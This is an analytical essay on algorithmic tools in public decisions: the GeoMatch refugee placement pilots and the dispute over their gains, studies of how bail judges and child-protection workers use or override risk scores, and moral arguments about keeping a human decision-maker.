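The team does not appear to have published any employment results from the trial. In November 2023 it was waiting for outcomes three years after placement. The Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*, an undated summary by the project's partners, reports that the tool had helped place over 1,000 families but that the outcomes were not yet ready to analyse. Winters's *WHO PICKS YOUR TOWN?*, a newsletter article critical of the project, cites a Stanford account from March 2026 in which the Swiss and Dutch pilots were still under way. AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023, updated in 2024) quotes the Swiss justice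 minister, Beat Jans, as saying, before any results were available, that ETH Zurich predicts a significant increase in employment and lower welfare costs.

In the United States, the resettlement agency now called Global Refuge began using GeoMatch in 2023 for refugees without existing ties in the country. By the time of the partners' summary, staff had generated recommendations for over 1,600 people. Winters reports that the first version mainly simplified the work and spread arrivals evenly across sites, and that the developers later added recommendations based on predicted employment. The total therefore overstates how many placements those predictions could have influenced.

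American staff seem to have welcomed the tool. Helen Pursel, who oversees placements at the agency, says in the partners' summary that it saves her time by putting case details and available places on one screen. In Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement*, one of the developers describes the goal as a tool that placement officers "would fully own". The Swiss system of 2005 gave caseworkers an extra website to consult and did none of their existing work for them, which may partly explain why they neglected it. But a tool can save officers time without improving where refugees end up, and busy officers have an obvious reason to accept a recommendation that is already on the screen.

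The Dutch Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers began its project in 2021 and wants to place refugees in 35 labour-market regions. LMU Munich's *Refugee Integration through Algorithmic Location Matching* dates the pilot from 2024. The agency aims to raise first-year employment by four percentage points, or one third, which implies an increase from about 12 to 16 per cent.

The pilots also differ in what counts as success. The Swiss model predicts employment after three years, while the original American one predicted employment 90 days after arrival. The Dutch model counts refugees as successful if they have any paid work, even for a day, in the year after they move into their housing. A region with many short seasonal jobs could therefore score well in the Dutch model and badly in a model like the Swiss one.

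### The dispute over the projected gains

The best-known figures for GeoMatch come from simulations that its developers published in 2018, before any of the pilots. Stanford HAI reports that projected employment rose by roughly 40 per cent in the United States and 75 per cent in Switzerland. The developers used the same models to choose the placements and to evaluate them, which risks the winner's curse. The refugee simulation by Bastani and colleagues produced a false gain in this way.

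Bastani and colleagues made each refugee's chance of work the average of a score for the person and a score for the place, so that no placement could raise the expected number in work. When every place is full, moving people around doesn't change the total of the personal scores or the total of the place scores.

Part of the false gain can come from *regularisation*, a standard technique that shrinks estimates the data barely support. Suppose nearly all earlier refugees went to one city and very few to a small town. In both places, each step down in education lowers a refugee's chance of work by 10 percentage points. With so few people in the town, the data barely show whether education matters everywhere or only in the city, so regularisation leads the model to attribute 5 points to education in general and 5 to education in the city. The model then predicts that a refugee one step below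 average in education loses 10 points in the city but only 5 in the town. The algorithm sends him to the town for a gain of 5 points that doesn't exist. A second model fitted to other refugees would make the same error, so it would appear to confirm the gain.

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the developers before publishing it. The developers replied in May 2026 with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). The paper re-estimated the American gains using data on refugees whom the agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. The agency's placements of refugees without existing ties were close to random, because they were unrelated to the refugees' job prospects.

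The table shows some of their estimates in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. About 34 per cent of the refugees had actually found work. The *local* method is doubly robust and calculates the odds of a match separately among the people the algorithm recommends for each place.

| Data | Matching placements only | Doubly robust | Doubly robust, local | Models' own predictions |
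|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 13.2 |
| Original data, small places grouped | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) | 12.5 |
| All of 2016, new models | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) | 8.4 |

The intervals are wide because few placements match the algorithm's recommendations. With 43 equally likely locations, the number in the simulation by Bastani and colleagues, only about 23 in every 1,000 refugees would have gone to the recommended location. Grouping the small places produces more matches but changes the rule, since anyone recommended for the group then gets one of its places at random. In one version with grouping, the estimate based only on matching placements reached 20.7 points.

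Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results. They suggest that regularisation may have led their models to underestimate how much the best location differs from one refugee to another, which would make the predicted gains too small rather than too large. Both sides appeal to regularisation, which can push the error in either direction.

The reply makes it more likely that the gains are real. Every estimate in the table is positive, and those based on the models' own predictions are not consistently higher than the others. But the estimates use overlapping groups of refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen separate studies would be. The ordinary doubly robust estimate for the original data is compatible with anything from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 23.6. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because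 the formula treats individuals as if the agency had placed them separately, when families moved together. A moderate gain seems the best guess for the United States, but its size is very uncertain. The reply provides no new estimate for Switzerland, where the projected gain was largest.

All of these figures describe what would happen if officers followed every recommendation. The 2005 Swiss trial observed real caseworkers but could not estimate the value of the recommendations. If the current Swiss trial reports both employment and what officers did with each recommendation, it could show how the recommendations affect employment given how officers actually use them.

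### Contesting a placement in the Netherlands

The most detailed evidence on the officer's role comes from 35 documents that researchers at Utrecht University and investigative journalists obtained through freedom-of-information requests for *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026). They include the technical documentation and an audit by Deloitte.

Before GeoMatch, an employee interviewed the refugee and recommended a region, considering job prospects, close relatives, medical advice and softer considerations such as extended family. Under the new procedure, GeoMatch gives the employee three suggestions after the interview, before she drafts a recommendation. She can add up to three of her own, and a separate official picks one region from the combined list. The government's Algorithm Register entry, *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024), mentions only that an employee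 uses the advice to determine the region.

The procedure allows employees to use private knowledge. If a refugee says that a cousin who owns a restaurant in Groningen has offered him work, the employee can add Groningen to the list. But a different official makes the choice, and may know about the cousin only if the employee writes it down. In the job centres described earlier, the person who heard about a job offer could act on it herself.

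Alajak and colleagues found that employees cannot see why GeoMatch suggests a region. The agency agreed with the developers to withhold charts of how much each characteristic contributes to the predictions, on the grounds that "focusing too much on individual predictions would present an incomplete picture". The example of the two families partly supports this reasoning. An employee who saw only A's figures would think the algorithm had made a mistake, when it had reserved the southern place for B. But she needs to know that this was the reason to contest the suggestion effectively. She would need to see the family's predicted chances in each region and the algorithm's estimate of how much each place is worth to others.

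She could not have learned this from the withheld charts, which rank characteristics by how much they help to predict employment within one region. A placement depends on how a characteristic changes the difference in employment chances between regions, and the charts do not show this for age or for skills. If being young raised everyone's chance of work by 20 percentage points in all 35 regions, age would come near the top of every chart without affecting where anybody went. The charts alone therefore do not support the conclusion of Alajak and colleagues that GeoMatch does not match people by skill in any meaningful way, which they base on age, marital status and the date of assignment ranking well above previous work experience.

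Some of their other criticisms give an employee better grounds to object to a suggestion. The data omit current demand for labour in each region, so the models cannot account for a factory that has just opened or closed. The developers also excluded refugees who had moved to a second or third region, because it was unclear which region to credit with their later work. About 20 per cent of refugees in the Netherlands relocate, and some probably left because their first placement was bad.

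Refugees get even less information about the tool than employees do. The agency's website explains that a computer system estimates their chances of work in different regions, but it gives little detail about how and doesn't mention opting out. Staff have no clear instructions on how to explain the tool. Refugees have no direct input into the final choice, and the official can override a preference they hold because of family or community ties, even when the employee supports it. Some of these limits predate the algorithm. The Dutch authorities used to allocate refugees mainly by the size of each municipality, and refugees who disliked the result had no prediction to challenge then either.

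The study shows what the procedure allows on paper. Alajak and colleagues did not interview employees or refugees, so they could not establish how often employees add a region or how often the official chooses it. An employee who objects to a placement also cannot change the choices built into the model, such as which predictors it uses. The developers projected annual savings of €5.3 million, or €4.5 million without sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity. The agency has to decide whether to give up the €0.8 million a year, however freely its employees can add regions.

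### How far governments have gone

In 2023 Rehill and Biddle knew of no government where causal estimates drove decisions about people. The cases in this section qualify that claim but do not clearly refute it. In 2005 Swiss caseworkers could consult estimates of how each programme would affect a client, and GeoMatch has since given such estimates to officials who place refugee families. GeoMatch's models only predict employment, but comparing their predictions for different places makes no sense unless they show what would happen to the same family in each place. Using the predictions this way is therefore causal, whatever the developers call the models.

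In all of these pilots, an official formally makes the decision. The American profiling system has direct power, but it uses risk scores rather than causal estimates. LMU Munich's project page lists GeoMatch, including a 2022 test in Norway, and four other tools for matching refugees to places. It describes all five as support for human decision-makers. In Canada, the developers have tested GeoMatch with economic immigrants, who use its suggestions to choose for themselves where to live.

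The numbers are also small so far, at about 1,000 families in Switzerland and 1,600 refugees in the United States, according to the partners' summary. Winters could not establish whether Global Refuge was still using the tool after 2025. Use in the Netherlands would be much larger, as the agency there expects GeoMatch to help it place over 35,000 refugees a year.

Whether GeoMatch has only indirect power at that scale will depend on how often officials override it. According to the Stanford account that Winters relays, the team tracks overrides. If the Dutch agency published how often its officials choose a region that GeoMatch did not suggest, outsiders could tell whether the officials are still making the decision.

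## What officials do with risk scores

Judging whether officials are right to depart from an algorithm's suggestions takes more than counting how often they do so. Researchers have studied this question mainly with risk scores, because few agencies yet use estimates of treatment effects. Most of the field evidence comes from American bail hearings and child-protection agencies. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant sees a score for how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. Child-protection staff deciding whether to investigate a family see a score for how likely the child is to end up in foster care.

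### How readily people defer

Officials can trust a score too much or too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A person makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and an error of commission when she acts on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, leads people to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. In the research the paper reviews, time pressure and complex tasks made people rely on machines too much, while having to answer to others for their decisions made them more careful.

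For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public, recruited as online workers, to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. Even those who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score itself, and they could not tell how accurate they or the score had been. Seeing the score also raised their predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. In the pair's 2021 experiment, 2,140 lay people made simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans. Seeing the scores changed how much weight they gave to risk. Those deciding on loans became more cautious and granted 8.3 per cent less aid. A score can therefore improve someone's predictions and still lead to worse decisions, if it draws attention away from the other aims of a policy.

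Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias in three Dutch survey experiments. They gave participants the same prediction but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert in any of the experiments, which included 605 people in the first, 904 in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third. These results make it unlikely that people trust algorithms more than human experts, though they could still trust both too much.

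Participants in the second experiment also showed *selective adherence*, meaning they followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype about a group. Again, the source of the advice made no significant difference. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

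Real judges respond to advice, possibly for reasons other than trust. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received bail recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. The recommendations changed decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Albright suggests that judges expect less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. A judge who releases a defendant against advice takes all the blame if he commits a crime, but if the tool recommended release, she can point to the recommendation.

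Electoral pressure seems to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to their usual habits soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so following the advice more often did not make their decisions noticeably more effective.

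### Catching a faulty score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a score from 1 to 20 for its child-protection hotline in August 2016. When the tool flagged a family with a child at high risk of foster care, the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault made the system read some records as zero, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and studied what workers did on 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017.

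The workers took the tool's scores into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71 per cent of the families that a correct score would have flagged, up from 58 per cent, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent. But they did not always follow the scores. They investigated 66 per cent of the families the tool flagged, and only 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose risk the tool had understated and about 30 per cent of the rest. Of the families investigated in this range, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose risk had been understated and 15 per cent of the others.

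These figures are good evidence that people can protect an agency from a technical fault, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that works, because their decisions were compared mainly with the score the tool should have produced. The workers were also well placed to notice this fault because they could still open the correct records and had learned the job before the tool existed, which will not be true of staff who join later. Most of the errors were also small, so a family flagged by mistake might have belonged just below the threshold, and investigating it was not necessarily wrong.

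### Bail judges who override a working score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used defendants' later behaviour to evaluate judges' overrides of algorithmic recommendations. They studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using data that start in October 2016, according to NBER, which published the paper. Under the law there, judges must release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, and may consider only information relevant to the risk of misconduct.

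The researchers compared a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to separate her skill from her strictness. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 miss court or commit a crime. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her departures from the algorithm's ranking caused two additional cases.

Nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, which statisticians call the *selective labels problem*. Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, so different judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a given score, they observed how misconduct varied between stricter and more lenient judges. They then extended that pattern to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone below the score.

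On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10 per cent did better in both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had made those decisions at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so counting overrides could not have distinguished them. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also placed too much weight on an out-of-state address, and they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in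 which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement but had similar years of experience.

The results for the hotline workers and the bail judges are easier to reconcile because the two groups faced different tasks. A worker in Allegheny County could discover that a score was wrong by reading the file. A judge who overrides an algorithm that is working properly replaces its forecast with their own, and most of the judges forecast less accurately than the algorithm.

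### A trial in child protection

People may also use a score without following or overriding it. In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose which households' risk scores the teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

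The score summarised a family's history with the agency and did not reflect the new allegation. Teams could ignore it, but looked it up in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available. To measure harm, the researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into an index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injury fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, a drop of 21 per cent that was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

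The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. With the score, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent without it. The children the teams did not investigate also had slightly less harm in their later hospital records, which suggests that more of them were safe without an investigation.

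Notes from the meetings give some idea of how this happened. Teams with the score talked more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a long history and left them more time to consider the new allegation in light of it.

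The law ruled out a trial of letting the score alone decide whom to investigate, since staff have to investigate some allegations whatever the score. The researchers instead estimated a best case for the algorithm, assuming that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have come to no extra harm if left alone. Even then, for realistic effects of an investigation, the estimated harm was no lower than under the teams with the score. The difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that workers with the score would do better than automation is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The score was also a weak version of automation to compare against, because it predicted removal to foster care from past records and did not use the current report.

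### The pair against either alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and found that people helped by an AI tend to do worse than whichever of the two performs better alone. The average loss was 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together tended to improve results where people alone did better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone did better. Comparing against the better of the two is a demanding benchmark, because an agency may not know beforehand which that is. An official helped by an algorithm can also do worse than the algorithm alone but better than the official would unaided.

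A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested risk scores in a real court. For a random half of cases, a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature bond. Kosuke Imai and colleagues first described the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

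| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

A comparison of the first two columns shows that the judge would have agreed with the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing it, and that seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. An agency that reported a 75 per cent agreement rate as a sign of deference would badly overstate the tool's influence.

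The researchers then asked whether the advice reduced mistakes. They counted bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well without it. They could not observe this for anyone who got bail, but the random allocation let them measure the difference in mistakes between the two halves. Suppose each half has 100 defendants, and the same unknown number in each would behave well if released without bail. If the judge releases 60 of the defendants who would behave well without bail in one half and 64 in the other, she has imposed needless bail on four fewer people in the second half, whatever the unknown number is.

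Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. They could only estimate a range for the PSA's performance alone, but it would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model they tested on the same facts, was also too harsh. Whether the judge did better than the PSA depends on how one weighs needless bail against mistaken release. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable only if needless bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear.

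This seems to contradict the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which the algorithm did better than most judges. Part of the reason may be that Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin recommendations called for cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge required it in about 25 per cent. A strict threshold will lead to more needless bail even if the tool ranks defendants well. An agency's algorithm could therefore rank people by risk better than its officials do, yet produce worse decisions because of its threshold.

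The Wisconsin trial's result also depends on a single judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, and that judge could have belonged to the skilled minority that Angelova and colleagues found. *Triage Score* (2026) describes another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, and uses its data to assess and improve the instrument.

### Whether overseers stop discrimination

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased algorithm. They asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was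 biased.

Human oversight therefore did not prevent the discrimination. Replacing the algorithm with the fair system reduced gender bias in participants' choices, but not nationality bias. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to a summary by the European Commission. The summary also highlights the need for guidance on when to override the system. Guidance may not be enough, because discrimination can be very hard to see in a single case. For example, an overseer who rejects a woman on a system's advice cannot tell whether it would have recommended a man with the same record.

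Overrides can also introduce unequal treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced a risk score. Judges in whiter counties followed the score more closely, and individual judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

The child-protection studies are more encouraging. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign in Allegheny County that workers were less willing to follow the tool for one racial group than another. In Colorado, teams that were not shown the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. Teams that saw the score investigated both groups at about the same rate. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in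 some of the groups compared, so the size of this change is very uncertain. Gaps in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children also narrowed, but the change was not statistically significant.

Grimon and Mills estimate that basing decisions on the Colorado algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children. The workers and the algorithm each seem to have reduced one of the other's biases, but an agency cannot count on this happening.

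### From risk scores to treatment choice

In the bail studies, the right decision depended on one potential outcome, Y(0), which is how the defendant would behave if released. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice finds out whether her forecast was correct. She never finds out how the people she detains would have behaved, but researchers can estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges released. Whether bail would have changed a defendant's behaviour is not part of the score.

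For a training course, the right decision depends on Y(1) − Y(0), the course's effect on the jobseeker, which cannot be observed whether or not he enrols. Researchers could repeat the Colorado trial in a job centre, because it compared average outcomes between two random groups. But they could not use Ben-Michael and colleagues' method to measure how advice changed the rate of mistaken decisions, because it relied on cases where the outcome showed whether the decision was right, such as those of released defendants. It would also be harder to identify the caseworkers who choose programmes well. The Danish practice of allocating jobseekers by birthday would give researchers similar groups of clients to compare, but a caseworker may help her clients through good advice in meetings as well as through her choice of programme.

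The skill of the better bail judges may not carry over to choosing treatments. They used private information to predict misconduct, whereas a caseworker has to predict how much a course would change a person's outcome.

People may add less to a causal model than the Colorado result suggests. The risk score did not estimate who would benefit from an investigation, and Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers partly judged this themselves. A child may have a high score because of a long history with the agency, but gain little from another visit if staff investigated the family a few months ago. In the year before the new report, the agency had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the highest score. Officials who depart from a risk score may thus be accounting for the effect of a visit, which the score leaves out. They would have less to correct if an algorithm already estimated that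 effect.

Angelova and colleagues summarise some more direct evidence from medicine on departures from treatment advice. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment, and that many doctors' choices were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. Guidelines are cruder than individual estimates, but both studies concern the kind of choice a caseworker would make.

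How much officials defer to risk scores is the finding least likely to apply in other settings. Swiss caseworkers with access to SAPS chose its top recommendation no more often than those without it, while Albright's bail judges changed many marginal decisions in response to recommendations. The difference may depend more on the setting than on the type of estimate. The Swiss caseworkers had to log in to a separate system and gained nothing by following it, whereas in Colorado a colleague read the score aloud at a meeting, and a bail judge might hope that a recommendation would protect her from blame. A job centre that required caseworkers to justify every override, but not their agreement, would give them a similar reason to defer. It could measure the effect by repeating the Swiss comparison of caseworkers with and without access to the recommendations.

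## Moral arguments for and against a human decision-maker

Even if a trial showed that more jobseekers found work when the office always followed its algorithm than when caseworkers could override it, many people would still object to automating the assignments. Some would say that the size of a gain does not determine who should get help, and others that a jobseeker whose benefit is at stake should be able to talk to whoever decides her case. An office could meet some of these objections by choosing its rule openly, explaining it and taking responsibility for the results. Other objections may require an official to consider each jobseeker.

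### What an effect estimate leaves out

An estimated effect is a factual claim about what a treatment would change, but who ought to get the treatment is a question of justice. Rehill and Biddle worry that officials who rely on effect estimates will confuse the two and treat a low estimate as a sign that someone does not deserve help. This confusion is more harmful when the people with the least are not the ones who would gain the most. Rehill and Biddle use a cash programme in Niger to show how this can happen, contrary to a common assumption.

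In an experiment in Niger published in 2016, Aker and colleagues found that extremely poor people who received payments through their mobile phones did better than those who received cash. The experiment covered only areas with a mobile signal, and households without a phone were given one. Rehill and Biddle imagine extending the programme to remote areas with poor coverage, where it would do less for people because they would have to spend time collecting cash or would have unreliable access to their money. The experiment did not test this, but it is plausible, and the same thing could happen in a job centre. A training course does less for a woman who has no childcare or lives far from a bus route. If the office ranks people by τ(x), the estimated effect of the course on people with their characteristics, her lack of childcare or transport lowers her chance of getting help with unemployment.

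The obvious reply is that a government can write need into the rule. Suppose a payment provides 50 extra meals a month for a household in a connected village and 30 for one in a remote village, where people have less to eat to begin with. A government that cares more about the remote household can give it a weight, w(x), and rank households by

w(x) × τ(x)

With a weight of 2 for remote households and 1 for the others, the scores are 60 and 50, so the remote household comes first. Any weight above about 1.67 would do the same. The government could publish the weight, and voters could object to it. If the government left the decision to officials, each would apply their own view of need, much as Swiss caseworkers pursued different goals for their clients.

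Weights cannot express every moral claim, however. If a treatment would do nothing for someone, her weighted benefit is zero no matter how large her weight is. She may still have a strong claim to some other kind of help, but an algorithm that chooses from a fixed list of treatments cannot add one that is missing. Rehill and Biddle also see a philosophical difference between offering people a more suitable programme and refusing them a slightly useful one to save money.

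Other claims do not depend on effects. *Consistency in Administrative Law* discusses an English case about an official who assessed compensation. Lord Bingham, one of the judges, explained that the assessor could award only exactly what he thought the claimants deserved. An estimate of how much the money would improve their lives would have been irrelevant. Job training seldom works this way, though an office that had promised someone a place might owe it to him even if another client would gain more.

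This argument requires people to choose the outcome, the weights and the list of treatments, but it does not require a caseworker to repeat those choices for each client, because a judgement about how much remote households matter applies to every case.

### Selecting people or helping everyone

Effect estimates could also encourage a minister who leaves every decision to humans to restrict a programme to the people who gain most. Rehill and Biddle warn of this, and argue that the methods are not ideologically neutral if they lead officials to think about keeping costs down rather than meeting needs. A government that wants to make cuts can use the estimates to find where cuts would cause the smallest measured loss. Rehill and Biddle cite studies of household energy use in which researchers used causal forests to decide who should not receive a "nudge", even if it might have helped those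 people a little.

A small difference in effects may not be worth acting on. Suppose a programme costs €200 per person and is worth €150 each to 200 people and €340 each to another 800. Excluding the first group saves €40,000 and forgoes €30,000 of benefit, a net gain of €10,000. If collecting the data, running the model and handling complaints costs €15 per person, or €15,000 in total, the office would do better to help everyone, even though the estimates are correct. Universal programmes may also win wider public support, and some people think the state has a moral duty to provide certain kinds of help to all.

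Some goods are too scarce to give to everyone. Rehill and Biddle give the example of newly approved COVID-19 vaccines, which governments had to ration. Universal provision also makes little sense for a treatment that harms some people. Orientation training in Flanders, for example, reduced jobseekers' time in work on average over 30 months. The case for helping everyone is much stronger for payments and reminders than for compulsory courses.

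Rehill and Biddle also accept that keeping useful information from policymakers would be alarming. Their worry is a reason to ask whether a programme needs to select people at all before building a rule to select them. It does not favour caseworkers over algorithms, since a universal programme doesn't need either to decide who gets in.

### Facts that no rule foresaw

Binns (2022) defends human judgement as a way to secure *individual justice*, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) makes a related argument about courts, that the law has traditionally drawn its credibility from careful evaluation of the individual, whereas predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in a population. On this view, a decision that is right for most people with the same record can still wrong one of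 them.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts a case, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, that shows the appeal of a human decision-maker. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check that gathered data from the web flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

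But the discretion that lets officials respond to unforeseen facts also lets them act on prejudice or decide similar cases differently from one another. From 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more discretion by ruling that sentencing guidelines no longer bound them. Huq treats the guidelines as a very simple algorithm to which the court added human review. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. One study he cites found that a defendant could receive six more months in prison merely because of which judge heard the case. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew. Huq doubts that these changes came from judges tailoring sentences to individual circumstances, though that is possible.

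English judges have accepted some inconsistency to allow for individual judgement. In the compensation case, the court held that the assessor could depart from an earlier approach if he had good reason, and that a lawful assessment did not become unlawful because it was inconsistent with another lawful one. Inconsistency is easier to defend when two assessors have thought hard about what someone deserves than when, as in Denmark, a jobseeker's birthday determines her caseworker and so affects which programme she gets.

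Defenders of discretion can reply that people with identical records are not always alike. If two 45-year-old machinists have the same work history but one has a job offer, sending both on a course treats different cases the same. Both sides can therefore appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. They disagree about whether officials can be trusted to find the differences that matter and ignore the rest.

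Individual justice in Binns's strict sense is also a poor fit for choosing treatments. A judge deciding on a punishment can concentrate on what the defendant did, but a caseworker has to predict what a course would do for a client. That requires generalising from other people, as the model does, and usually from far fewer cases. Her advantage is that she can find out facts about this client that the model lacks.

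That advantage supports giving officials a narrower role than deciding every case. Taylor needed someone to check a fact, and an official can do that well without being good at predicting treatment effects. The results on overrides are much less encouraging when officials replace a working algorithm's forecast with their own. A caseworker could ask every client whether anything would prevent attendance or make the course unnecessary, and the office could act on the answer without letting the caseworker choose the programme.

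Leaving people to raise such facts on appeal would take less time, but Huq points out that reviewers may introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose an agency refuses housing assistance to 600 people, 60 of them wrongly, and 200 of the 600 appeal, including 30 of those wrongly refused. If reviewers correct 20 of the 30 mistakes but reverse 34 of the 170 correct refusals, the number of errors rises from 60 to 74. The 30 wrongly refused people who did not appeal still get no assistance.

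Huq argues in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that people who appeal are likely to be richer and better informed than those who don't. For example, families who challenge a predicted exam grade may have more money and confidence than families who accept one. Appeals could then leave a disadvantaged group with a larger share of the errors. Asking every client a routine question avoids much of this problem, because nobody has to know how to complain.

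### Who answers for a bad assignment

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a *responsibility gap* in 2004. He started from the view that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. If a machine keeps learning after its release, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do. It may then cause harm for which neither the machine nor any person can fairly be held responsible.

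Few assignment rules are this unpredictable. An office can freeze a policy tree, print it and work out in advance which programme any client would get. Whoever approved it cannot claim that its assignments surprised them, though its effects on people still may. A causal forest comes closer to Matthias's case because it is hard to follow. Rehill and Biddle think that a gap between what an automated system does and what people can reasonably know about it can itself cause bad decisions.

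The people in charge may sometimes want a gap in responsibility. Rehill and Biddle mention the danger that policymakers will use a complex model to disguise an unpopular choice or avoid personal responsibility for it. A minister who wanted to end training for older workers could choose an outcome measured over a short period, so that the model estimates little benefit for them, and present the result as a technical finding. A caseworker reviewing each file would be unlikely to expose this, so someone would have to ask the minister why she chose that outcome.

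A person included in each decision appears to be responsible for it but may have very little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can likewise take the blame for a failure and protect the technology and its builders.

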